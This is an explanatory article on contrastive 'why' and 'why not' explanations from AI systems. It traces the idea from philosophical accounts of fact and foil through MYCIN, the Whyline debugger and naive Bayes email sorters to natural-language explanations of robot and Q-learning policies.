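# "Why" and "why not" questions to AI systems: contrastive explanations from rule-based controllers and Q-learning agents to neural networks

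## What do "why" and "why not" ask of a system?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what a computer system has done. The systems range from a page of hand-written rules that steer a robot arm to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. The person asking may be a borrower whom a bank has turned down or an engineer looking for a fault. Many of their questions amount to "Why did the system do this?" or "Why did it not do something else?" Answering them takes different information, so a good answer to one can be useless for the other.

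Philosophers worked out much of the difference between the two questions in the 1980s. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which drew on more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, applied their results to AI. One of the most important findings, according to Miller, is that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't name the alternative.

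### Fact and foil

In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which is what the system actually did, and Q is the foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. A factual explanation answers "why P?" by naming what led to P in the actual case. A contrastive explanation answers "why P rather than Q?" by giving only what makes the difference between P and Q.

One fact can have many foils. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) uses the stock example of leaves that turn yellow in November. One person may ask why they turn yellow in November rather than January, and another why they turn yellow rather than blue. Shortening days help explain the timing and leaf pigments help explain the colour, so an answer to one question would not satisfy the person who asked the other.

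A made-up lending model takes two inputs, income and debt, both in thousands. It subtracts twice the debt from the income and approves the loan if the resulting score is 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 40 − 2 × 15 = 10, so the model rejects the loan.

The system refused because the score was 10 and approval requires 20. Income added 40 to the score and debt subtracted 30. This factual explanation answers the "why" question completely, since nothing else enters the calculation.

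The applicant may ask why the model refused rather than approved. One answer is that with a debt of 10, the score would have been 40 − 20 = 20, and the model would have approved. Another is that with an income of 50, the score would have been 50 − 30 = 20, with the same result. These are changed-input answers, which describe how the input would have to differ for the system to give the foil. Both are correct, and so is an income of 44 with a debt of 12, or any other pair of figures where income minus twice the debt equals 20.

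Asking for the smallest change breaks the tie only if we choose how to measure change. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) lists minimal change among the properties a counterfactual explanation should have, and logicians have exact definitions of a smallest answer for decision trees and some other models. In the lending example, the debt answer is smaller in money (a fall of 5 against a rise of 10), but the income answer is smaller in proportion (a rise of a quarter against a fall of a third). The lending formula doesn't determine which measure to use. That depends on the applicant, who may find it easier to pay off a car than to get a raise.

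Changing the foil changes the answer even when the fact stays the same. Suppose the bank adds a third outcome, review by a clerk, for scores from 15 up to 20. If the applicant asks "why did you refuse me rather than send me to a clerk?", the answer is that a debt of 12.5 or an income of 45 would have been enough.

### What makes the difference

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for choosing which causes to cite, called the difference condition. An explanation of why P rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates this with two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the contrast,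 although it is still a cause of his paresis.

Lipton set this against an earlier proposal by David Lewis, who asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis's own example was that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. The explanation works only if the other case really lacked the corresponding cause, here an invitation from Oxford.

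The same test works on the loan. A second applicant has the same income of 40 but a debt of 8, scores 24, and gets the loan. Debt explains why the bank refused the first applicant and approved the second, because their incomes match. A third applicant has the same debt of 15 as the first but an income of 55, scores 25, and also gets the loan. Here, income explains the difference. Lipton says that the comparison narrows the question by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. The question "What would have been different, had the bank approved?" has no single answer on its own, but if everything the first applicant has in common with the second stays the same, the only answer is a lower debt.

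Lipton also admitted that his account has gaps. Real cases seldom differ in just one respect, and sometimes the differences favor opposite outcomes. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 4 scores 22 and gets the loan despite the lower income. Lipton left open questions such as whether an explanation of the first applicant's refusal should mention income at all. Another gap, which matters more for software, is that his condition works smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare but less well when there is only one. For example, someone who asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell has no second thermometer in mind.

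Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, builds on that distinction to separate two forms of question. The counterfactual form, "Why P rather than Q?", concerns a single situation, and its foil, Q, is hypothetical. The bi-factual form, "Why P now but Q then?", concerns two situations, and both outcomes happened. Asking why the bank refused this applicant but approved the others is bi-factual. So is asking why the bank refused someone this year whom it approved last year, or why an updated version of the model gives a different result on the same figures. Clinicians in intensive care have made a similar request, to see past patients who had looked like the present one, whatever their diagnosis. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that took up the bi-factual form.

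Miller defines both forms using structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the others. In the lending example, the variables are income, debt, score and decision. Miller starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A condition is an actual cause of an outcome if both are true, the outcome would not have occurred had the condition been different (with some chosen set of other variables held at their actual values), and no part of the condition is superfluous. A contrastive cause is then a pair of different values of the same variable. The first helped to bring about the fact, and the second would have helped to bring about the foil in some situation that the model allows. This definition excludes whatever the fact and foil have in common, as Lipton wanted. It also mostly solves the problem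 of the missing second thermometer, since anyone who has the model can run it again with other values.

Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of small animals using a table of features. In the table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger, and a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. The answer to why the program output "bee" rather than "fly" is that the animal has four wings rather than two, and a stinger rather than none. Its legs and eyes also contributed to the output "bee", but they do not belong in the answer because they are the same for a fly. The lending example also has two differences, a debt of 15 rather than 10 and an income of 40 rather than 50, but changing either one is enough to get the loan. If a bee loses only its stinger, it matches no row of the table, and the program outputs "unknown". A list of differences does not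 show this distinction, so an answer should also say whether the differences work singly or only together.

In Miller's account, if the model can never produce the foil, no pair exists, and the system should answer that the foil was impossible. An applicant who asks why the lending model did not offer a smaller loan should learn that the model can only approve or refuse. Miller also objects that most methods for answering why-not questions never state the difference. Their output is an altered case ("an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 15 would have got the loan"), which the person must compare with the original. This is easy with two figures but would be hard with two hundred.

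### Does every why-question have a foil?

Miller's survey takes it as established that explanations are always contrastive, but philosophers are less sure. Shan reviews their dispute, which has two parts, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*.

The first question is whether a plain "why P?" always implies a foil. Those who think so point to questions like "why did this sample of copper burn green?", which could mean green rather than yellow, burning rather than not burning, or this sample rather than another. Each reading needs its own answer. Opponents reply that a chemist may want to know what produces a green flame without having another colour in mind. Defenders can always read the chemist's question as "why green rather than not green?", but opponents regard that as a device to save the theory.

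The second part is whether "why P rather than Q?" reduces to two plain questions, "why P?" and "why not Q?". Dennis Temple argued that it does. Miller counters by applying a reply of Lipton's to the bee example. Someone who knows only the number of wings cannot fully explain either why the program output "bee" or why it did not output "fly", but can answer "why bee rather than fly?" by saying that the insect has four wings, not two. This seems to be a real counterexample to the reduction. A subtler version reads the contrastive question as "why P, given that it was going to be P or Q?". Shan finds this the most promising of the reductions but doubts that it removes the contrast, since the "given" clause brings the foil back in. Shan concludes that neither side has made its case.

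Some evidence suggests that people often give contrastive explanations without being prompted. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) asked ten annotators to answer 100 common-sense questions and explain their choices, with no instructions about the form of the explanation. The annotators explicitly contrasted the right answer with the wrong one in 76% of the examples from one set of questions and 64% from the other. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conversation, because every question offered exactly two options, which invites comparison. The results fit the claim that explanations are often contrastive better than the claim that they always are, though defenders of the stronger claim can say that the annotators had a contrast in mind in the remaining examples and did not write it down.

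People often leave out the foil, and this matters more to someone building a system than the dispute does. If there are two possible outcomes, the program has only one foil to guess. If a robot has twenty possible actions, there are nineteen, and a program that guesses the wrong one will give a true answer to a different question from the one the person meant.

### Classifiers and agents

The lending model is a classifier, meaning it gives each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The usual conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If the logits for bee, fly and beetle are 4, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. The ratio of bee to fly depends only on the gap between their logits, here 4 − 3 = 1,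 which makes bee about 2.7 times as likely. Changing the beetle logit changes all three probabilities but not that ratio. So "why bee rather than fly?" concerns the gap between two logits, while "why bee?" concerns all of them.

An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The standard description of its task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward (a number, which may be negative) for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

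The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward that the agent expects from taking that action and then following its policy, with later rewards discounted. An agent that has good Q-values can act well by picking the action with the highest one. Q-learning is a way of estimating them by trial and error. The agent starts with arbitrary guesses. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it corrects the guess:

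new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here γ is the discount on later reward, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Both are between 0 and 1.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with an agent of this kind, rewarded in thousands gained or lost. For applicants with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, its Q-value for approving starts at 0. The agent approves one such applicant and collects a fee of 1. The borrower then misses a payment, and the best action in that new state has an estimated value of −4. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, this experience gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6, and the Q-value moves halfway there, to −1.3. Refusing earns nothing, so its Q-value is 0. The agent will refuse the next such applicant, unless it deliberately tries the action that looks worse in order to learn more, as Q-learning agents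 occasionally do. When there are too many states to keep in a table, a neural network can estimate the Q-values instead.

### Two things that go by the name "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different. Researchers who study explanation use the word for two procedures. The first changes the input until the decision changes, which gives a changed-input answer. The second replaces the agent's action with the foil action and traces what would have followed, which gives a consequence answer.

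The literature on agents groups two kinds of answer under the same heading. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes methods that look for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, just as the loan applicant's "with a debt of 10" describes a similar application with a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for other actions the agent could have taken to reach a better outcome. In planning research, *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) similarly distinguishes answers that modify the input from answers that show what a plan with the foil action would or would not achieve.

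The meaning of "contrastive" also varies. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), some machine-learning researchers reserve it for explanations that list which features are present and which are absent. Readers who see either word in a paper have to check what the method computes to know what it means.

A classifier on its own can usually supply only a changed-input answer. The lending formula contains nothing about repayment, so it can't be used to answer "what would have happened had you approved?" The bank's learning agent can partly answer this, because its Q-value for approving is −1.3, an expected loss of 1.3 thousand. The applicant may reasonably find this unhelpful, since a Q-value combines all expected future outcomes into one number and doesn't show the missed payment behind it.

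*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that changed-input answers treat an agent like a classifier, with the state as input and the action as label, even though an agent's states are linked in time and the present state alone cannot fully explain the action. A fixed policy without randomness always gives the same action in the same state, so in that case the state does determine the action. But why the policy selects that action depends on what the action leads to, which a list of altered states leaves out.

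Merhout and Inclezan (2026) give an example of a fuller consequence answer in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. Their agent draws up hospital rosters under twenty rules, with a penalty for each broken rule. The penalty for leaving a shift short is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift that needs three nurses but has one incurs a penalty of 7. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. When someone asks about an assignment, the program checks which penalties a roster without it would have incurred. The reply has the form "the agent did this because otherwise X would have gone wrong", where X is the specific problem.

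That reply explains the roster because the agent used the same penalties to draw it up. Answers about consequences are not always based on what the system computed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision was good and need not describe how the system reached it. Suppose the bank's records show that most borrowers with a score of 10 default. A clerk could then truthfully tell the refused applicant that approval would probably have led to a default. That risk might even be why someone at the bank set the threshold at 20. But the formula produced the refusal by subtracting 30 from 40 and comparing the result with 20, without using the records.

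## How did people first put these questions to software?

Some of the earliest programs to answer "why" gave medical advice. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose drugs against them. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of MYCIN's rules was that if an organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that it is *Neisseria*.

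MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that led to conclusions about identity. Each condition in a rule became a smaller goal, which MYCIN tried to settle with other rules. If none could settle it, the program prompted the doctor for the answer.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in program code, the rule MYCIN was working on. The group realized that an English version would also help a doctor who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added a second one, HOW.

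In MYCIN, WHY meant "why do you want to know this?" In a session printed in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and it displays the rule it is using, with the conditions already established listed separately from the one still open. A second WHY moves up a level in the reasoning, and MYCIN replies that the category will help identify the organism. HOW moves down, to the basis for something already established. When the doctor asks how MYCIN determined that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites another rule. When the doctor asks the same about the Gram stain, it replies that the doctor supplied that information in question 11.

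Both commands read from a record called the history tree. Each node of the tree held a goal, the question or rules that MYCIN had used to pursue it, and the reason for any rule's failure. MYCIN also used the tree to answer why-not questions. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program found every rule that could have concluded "streptococcus" and looked up why each had failed. In the printed session, only one such rule existed, and it required a round organism. The doctor then asked why the organism wasn't round, and MYCIN replied that it was definitely a rod.

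This method works for almost any set of rules, but it names only one failed condition per rule. Others may also be false, so a round organism would not necessarily have been identified as streptococcus. The method also leaves out the fact, meaning the conclusion the system actually reached. In another example, MYCIN rated *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.7 for the same organism. A doctor who wanted to know why *E. coli* rated higher could see the rules behind each rating but had to compare them without MYCIN's help.

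MYCIN also couldn't explain why a rule was right. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes what happened when he tried to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but nobody had put that reason in the program. Unlike the bank clerk in the lending example, who could justify a refusal with records that played no part in it, MYCIN could report its own steps accurately but could not justify them.

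Questions about order exposed a similar gap. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. If a doctor asked why it had brought up alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might be only that the alcoholism rule had a lower number. Clancey found that the order of conditions within a rule often did reflect a specialist's strategy, but the program had no record of that strategy.

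### The Whyline

A programmer looking for a fault usually starts from something visible on the screen and has to guess which part of the code produced it. Ko and Myers's *Designing the Whyline* (2004) describes a debugger that lets programmers ask directly about what happens on the screen. It worked with Alice, a simple language for making interactive 3D scenes. In their earlier studies of people using Alice, 68% of the questions were about why something didn't happen.

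One Whyline user was making a Pac-Man game. Pac touched the ghost and should have shrunk, but didn't. She pressed a "why" button and got a menu of the objects in the scene, with what each had done or could have done. She picked "why didn't Pac resize .5?" The Whyline showed that a test in the code was false because Pac had already eaten the big dot. The program was working as written, and she had overlooked the dot.

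The menu was built from a record of the run, which showed what had happened, and from the code, which showed what could have happened, so every foil on it appeared in the code. The answers took three forms. Some traced the chain of events and tests behind the result. Others stated that the event could never happen, for instance because nothing in the program called the relevant code. The rest pointed out that the event had happened and the user had missed it.

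Ko and Myers compared five people who used the Whyline with four from an earlier study who didn't. In six debugging situations that arose in both groups, the Whyline cut the time to find the fault by an average factor of 7.8. Its users finished an average of 3.2 of the six tasks, compared with 2.25 for the others. The groups were tiny, and the researchers kept improving the tool between sessions, so the exact factor isn't reliable. The first participant, whose version lacked why-not questions, wanted to ask one and called the tool useless.

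A later version handled Java, a language professionals use. *Debugging Reinvented* (Ko and Myers, 2008) explains how it answers a why-not question about a line of code. The tool first checks whether the line ran. If not, it checks whether the surrounding procedure ran. If the procedure ran, the program may have skipped the line because a condition sent it down another branch or an error interrupted it. If the procedure didn't run, the tool repeats these checks for everything that could have called it.

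The Java Whyline comes close to a contrastive explanation when the question is about a value. Suppose a text box with invalid contents turns red if it is enabled and grey if it is disabled, and the user asks why the box isn't red. The tool compares the path through the code that would have produced red with the path that produced grey, and finds where they diverge. Both paths require invalid contents, but red also requires the box to be enabled, and it was disabled. A list of failed conditions would miss another case, in which the program did make the box red but a later line painted it black.

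Nine people, most of them self-described novices, used the Whyline to find a single bug and took a median of 4 minutes. In an earlier study, eighteen experienced Java developers had taken 10 minutes without it. The novices tended to ask why the line was blue and follow the answer. Experts using the Whyline were more likely to guess at a cause and then look for a question that would test it. Five test programs ran between 1.7 and 15 times slower while the Whyline recorded them.

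### Questions for a room

In *PervasiveCrystal*, Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues brought the why menu to rooms full of sensors and screens, such as those in a museum, where visitors, unlike programmers, can't be expected to read code. Each rule in the system has an event, a condition and an action. In one example, a rule plays a film when a camera senses motion, and another turns off the lights when a film starts. When a visitor waves at the screen, the film starts and the room goes dark. His handheld guide shows that the lights went out because a film started, and that the film started because the camera sensed motion. It also has a button to turn the lights back on.

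Later he waves again and nothing happens. The guide lists events that the rules could have caused but didn't, and he asks why the film didn't play. The answer is that the system sensed no motion. He then notices that the camera is unplugged, which no rule mentions. The system handles failures where a rule's event never occurred or its condition was false. Since nothing happened, there is no chain of events to trace back, so the system lists every possible cause. In a pilot study, all five people found the causes of events in three tasks, but four of them could program.

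Brian Lim and Anind Dey looked more broadly at what people want to ask such systems. Their Intelligibility Toolkit (2010) gives developers code for answering eight types of question. In the museum these would be:

- **inputs:** what does the room sense?
- **outputs:** what can it do?
- **what:** what is it doing now?
- **certainty:** how sure is it?
- **why:** why did the lights go out?
- **why not:** why didn't the film play?
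- **how to:** what would make the film play?
- **what if:** what will happen if I wave?

"Why not" and "how to" questions are easy to confuse. People ask "how to" to learn which conditions lead to an outcome in any situation, and "why not" to learn which of those conditions are missing in the current one. To ask "what if", a person changes the input and the program runs its rules on the altered version.

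The toolkit answers these questions for rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models (which infer a hidden sequence, such as a person's activities, from readings over time). For rules, its method resembles MYCIN's. The "why" answer lists the conditions of the rule that applied, and the "why not" answer lists the conditions that failed in the rules leading to the foil. Lim and Dey recommended offering "why" in every application of this kind but thought "why not" was more useful for particular applications, such as those involving high-risk tasks. They had tested several of the question types in a 2009 experiment with Daniel Avrahami.

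### When the program has learned its rules

A naive Bayes classifier learns from labelled examples how common each feature is in each class, and has no rules to list. An email sorter of this kind counts how often each word appears in each folder's messages. To score a folder for a new message, it multiplies the folder's share of past mail by the frequency in that folder of every word in the message. The method is "naive" because it treats the words within a folder as independent of one another.

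To compare two folders, A and B, we divide one score by the other and take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log [P(A | message) / P(B | message)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + sum over words of log [P(word | A) / P(word | B)]

P(A | message) is the probability of folder A given the message, P(A) is the folder's share of past mail, and P(word | A) is the word's frequency in that folder. Each word contributes one term, which favours A if it is positive and B if it is negative.

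Here is a made-up sorter with three folders and a message containing three words that matter. Word frequencies are per 10,000 words. Logarithms are base 2, so each +1 doubles the likelihood of Work relative to the other folder.

| | Work | Family | Travel | Work against Family | Work against Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past mail | 40% | 20% | 40% | +1 | 0 |
| "meeting" | 8 | 1 | 1 | +3 | +3 |
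| "budget" | 4 | 2 | 16 | +1 | −2 |
| "dinner" | 1 | 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +2 | +1 |

The sorter files the message under Work, which is four times as likely as Family and twice as likely as Travel. If the user asks "why Work rather than Family?", the answer lists the terms that favoured Work, which were "meeting" most of all, then "budget" and Work's larger share of past mail. "Dinner" favoured Family. With Travel as the foil, "budget" counts against Work, because this user's travel mail often mentions budget hotels.

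Unlike MYCIN's answer, this one compares the fact with the foil directly, and its terms add up to the whole difference between their scores. But it doesn't show how to get the foil. Without "meeting", Family would score higher than Work, but Travel would score higher than both, so the message would go to Travel. The user would also have to remove "budget" to get the message into Family. To give a changed-input answer, the system has to check every folder, but the list of terms covers only Work and Family.

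*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email sorter that lets people ask such questions and correct it by editing the answers. Someone who thinks "meeting" counts too heavily towards Work can reduce its weight, which also affects future messages. Such edits can go wrong. In the made-up sorter, if the user cuts the frequency of "meeting" in Work from 8 to 1, hoping to send the message to Family, it lands in Travel. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* describes the same two-way exchange, in which the system explains its predictions and the user explains corrections back.

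### Wording, foil and length

Designers of such a system have to decide how people will phrase their questions. MYCIN accepted typed English, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. It didn't keep track of the conversation, so doctors had to write "ORGANISM-1" each time they referred to that organism. Its developers also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the doctor already knew. A menu of questions avoids misreadings, but people have to find their question in it. When Ko and Myers sampled nine bug reports, they found a suitable menu question for eight, and the ninth requested a feature the program didn't have. Answers are easier to standardise. MYCIN filled blanks in ready-made sentences, and later robots did the same.

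The builder must also decide where the foil comes from. MYCIN let the doctor choose it, while the Whyline offered a list. A list can help even before anyone picks from it. One Alice user realised from the menu that she had mixed up two dots. A classifier could use the runner-up as the default foil, which is Travel for the message above. But someone surprised to find a sister's dinner invitation under Work probably expected Family. They would learn from the default answer that "budget" counted against Work, when it actually counted in favour of Work over Family.

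MYCIN kept its answers short by giving one rule at a time and letting the doctor ask for more. The Alice Whyline showed at most two tests when it explained why something had happened, and revealed earlier causes on request. An answer based on a sum is harder to shorten. If three words contribute +4 in total and fifty others contribute +0.1 each, the fifty add up to +5, so an answer that names only the top three leaves out more than half of the reason. It could also give the total for the rest, but the user would then learn that most of the reason lies in words too weak to list.

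## How can a robot with a hand-coded or Q-learned policy say why it did not act?

MYCIN and the Whyline answered questions using rules or code that a person had written. A Q-learned policy is instead a table of numbers or a neural network. A hand-coded controller does have readable code, but the person working next to the robot may not know how to read it. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers questions from a record of what the robot does, so it works the same way whether the controller is ordinary code, a Q-table or a neural network.

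The system accepts three questions:

- **"When do you...?"** names an action and asks for the situations in which the robot takes it.
- **"What will you do when...?"** names a situation and asks for the action.
- **"Why didn't you...?"** names an action that the robot failed to take on a particular occasion. That action is the foil.

### From a record to a sentence

The programmer first marks which variables in the controller describe the robot's state and which functions carry out its actions. While the controller runs, the system logs each state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. The logs form a graph with states as nodes and actions as links. The graph also shows which action the robot usually takes in each state.

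States in the graph are lists of values such as coordinates and sensor readings. To describe them in words, the programmer writes predicates, each a yes-or-no test on a state paired with a phrase such as "I am carrying a parcel". With six predicates, each state gets one of at most 2⁶ = 64 descriptions.

When someone asks "when do you unload?", the system matches the question to a template and picks out the action. It then finds the states in which unloading is the usual action and looks for a combination of predicates true of those states and false of the others. It puts the phrases for those predicates into an answer template to produce a sentence like "I unload when...". For "what will you do when...?", it finds the states that fit the description and reports what the robot does in them.

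The combination of predicates has to be short, or nobody will read it. Hayes and Shah shorten it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying yes-or-no formulas. Two predicates are enough to show how it works. A made-up delivery robot drives to its depot in three of the four possible situations:

| Carrying a parcel | Battery low | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | drive to the depot |
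| yes | no | drive to the depot |
| no | yes | drive to the depot |
| no | no | look for parcels |

A literal answer to "when do you drive to the depot?" would list the first three rows. The algorithm merges pairs of rows that differ in only one predicate and drops that predicate, because the robot drives to the depot in both rows. The first two rows differ only in the battery, so they merge into "carrying a parcel". The first and third differ only in the parcel, so they merge into "battery low". These two results can't be merged further, and together they cover all three rows, so the answer is "I drive to the depot when I am carrying a parcel or my battery is low".

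With more predicates, the merged descriptions can merge again, and the algorithm repeats this until no more can be combined. It then chooses the smallest set of the remaining descriptions that covers every state in question. The result is in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and".

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, quote an answer of this kind from a robot that inspects parts. The robot looks in the middle either when the stock feed is off, or when the feed is on and the robot is looking high and has not detected a part. The words "the feed is on" could be cut without changing when the sentence is true, because the first case already covers the feed being off. Most readers would probably want to keep them, though, since they make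 it clear that the two cases are separate.

Booth and her colleagues tested whether the or-of-ands form is as readable as people assume. They used Hayes and Shah's technique to produce "when do you...?" answers for agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game called chopsticks. They rewrote the answers in several logically equivalent forms. For each of 60 scenarios, 25 people used an answer to decide whether the agent would act. Participants were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds on average.

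The or-of-ands form was not significantly better than the others in accuracy, speed or confidence, though a sample of 25 could easily miss a small advantage. The study did find that longer formulas took more time, and 23 of the 25 participants said that "none of" was hard to follow. Booth and colleagues had also dropped two forms after a pilot because their answers were so long that people would not engage with them.

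The study deliberately included some agents that behaved badly, so that participants could not rely on common sense. One driving agent merged left if there was a vehicle to its left and its exit was not next, or if there was no vehicle in front. By asking a "when" question, a person can discover a dangerous policy like this before the robot has done anything wrong, whereas people ask "why didn't you?" only after something unexpected has happened.

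### "Why didn't you...?"

To answer a why-not question, the system searches outward from the current state for states in which the robot usually takes the action the user expected. It then compares the predicates of those states with those of the current state and reports the ones that differ.

Suppose someone asks an inspection robot, "Why didn't you inspect the part?" The stock feed is on, the robot's camera is pointed at the middle, and it has not detected a part. The nearest state in which it usually inspects differs only in that a part has been detected, so the robot answers that it had not detected a part. It also inspects in a more distant state, where the camera is pointed high. Comparing against that state would have added the camera's direction to the answer, even though the direction did not matter.

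Lipton's difference condition works best when there are two actual cases to compare, and the second comes from the log. The reply also states the difference explicitly, as Miller wanted. It is a changed-input answer that lists only the predicates that would have to change.

Like MYCIN's why-not answers, the robot's answer leaves out the fact, which here is what the robot did instead of inspecting. The answer would be the same whether the robot waited or did something else. That is enough for someone who wants to know what inspection requires, but someone who wants to know why the robot waited rather than inspected gets only half an explanation.

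The search also works only if the action appears in the log. The Whyline read the program's code, so it could report that an event was impossible. If a Q-learning robot has never unloaded at the north door, its log can't show whether it never would or hasn't yet been in a situation where it would.

### Three controllers

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three controllers. The first was an agent that used a table of Q-values to make deliveries on a grid. The second was a small neural network trained with Q-learning to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The third was the inspection robot's hand-coded controller.

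The method uses only states and actions, so it matters little that the controllers differ greatly inside. This makes the neural network the most interesting of the three, since an observer could learn almost nothing from a list of its weights. The pole also shows why the predicates are necessary. Its angle and speed vary continuously, so the exact same state hardly ever recurs, and a summary has to group similar states.

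Hayes and Shah compared the generated summaries with summaries by experts. This is a sensible check on whether the system identifies the conditions a knowledgeable person would mention, but experts have an advantage in wording. An expert could describe pole-balancing as "push towards the side where the pole is falling", which covers both directions. The system can produce this description only if someone has written a predicate for it; otherwise it must give separate answers for left and right.

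The researchers planted a fault in the inspection robot, and the why-not answer located it. If a part is in plain view and the robot replies that it has not detected one, the person should check the detector rather than the stock feed. The answer can help locate a fault without mentioning one, as long as it states a condition that the person can see is wrong.

The paper's abstract says that the system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but the paper includes no user tests. The planted fault shows that the answer contained the necessary information, but not that a factory worker would have asked the right question or understood the answer.

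### Where the answers go wrong

People have to write the predicates by hand, and the system can't mention anything they left out, just as the museum guide couldn't mention the unplugged camera. A missing predicate can also make an answer false. Suppose the inspection robot inspects only parts within 30 centimetres, but the closest available predicate is "I have detected a part". Parts at 20 and 50 centimetres then get the same description, although the robot inspects only the first. If it answers "I inspect when I have detected a part", it overstates how often it inspects, and Boolean minimisation can't correct the error.

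Situations that never occurred in the log cause another kind of error. In the delivery example, the log might contain no case of the robot carrying a parcel with a low battery. If the algorithm assumes that the robot does not go to the depot in that case, the answer is the clumsy "when I am carrying a parcel and my battery is not low, or when I am not carrying a parcel and my battery is low". If the algorithm may assume either outcome, it can give the shorter "when I am carrying a parcel or my battery is low". The shorter answer implies that the robot would go to the depot when carrying a parcel with a low battery, which nobody has observed. Such gaps are hard to avoid. Nine predicates would allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a log of 200 actions could not cover even half of them, though many of the rest might be impossible.

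More predicates would make the descriptions finer, but the work of minimising the descriptions grows exponentially with the number of predicates. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) gives the worst case for n predicates as proportional to 3ⁿ / ln n. This is about 9,000 for nine predicates and about 134 million for eighteen, the number that three robots with six predicates each would need.

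Boggess and her colleagues adapted the method to teams of robots that learn together. In one task, a drone and two ground vehicles rescue a victim, put out a fire and clear an obstacle. The straightforward adaptation took 72 milliseconds to answer a "when" question about three robots, far less than the worst case would suggest, but with four robots it had not finished after an hour.

The answers also had problems. The plain version gave two alternatives for when the drone rescues the victim. In both, the drone detects the victim. In one, the first ground vehicle does not detect the fire, and in the other, it does not detect the obstacle. Together these mean that the drone has found the victim and the vehicle isn't next to both the fire and the obstacle. The condition on the vehicle has nothing to do with rescuing anyone, so it presumably separated the two groups of states in the record by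 accident. The answer also leaves out the important condition, that a ground vehicle has to help.

The researchers then filtered out irrelevant robots, predicates and actions before minimising, which cut the time for the four-robot question to 31 milliseconds. In a study with 116 people, participants answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Some of this large gain came from outside the record, because the filters use knowledge that people supply in advance, including which robots must cooperate on a rescue. The mention of the ground vehicle in the filtered answer therefore comes partly from the designers.

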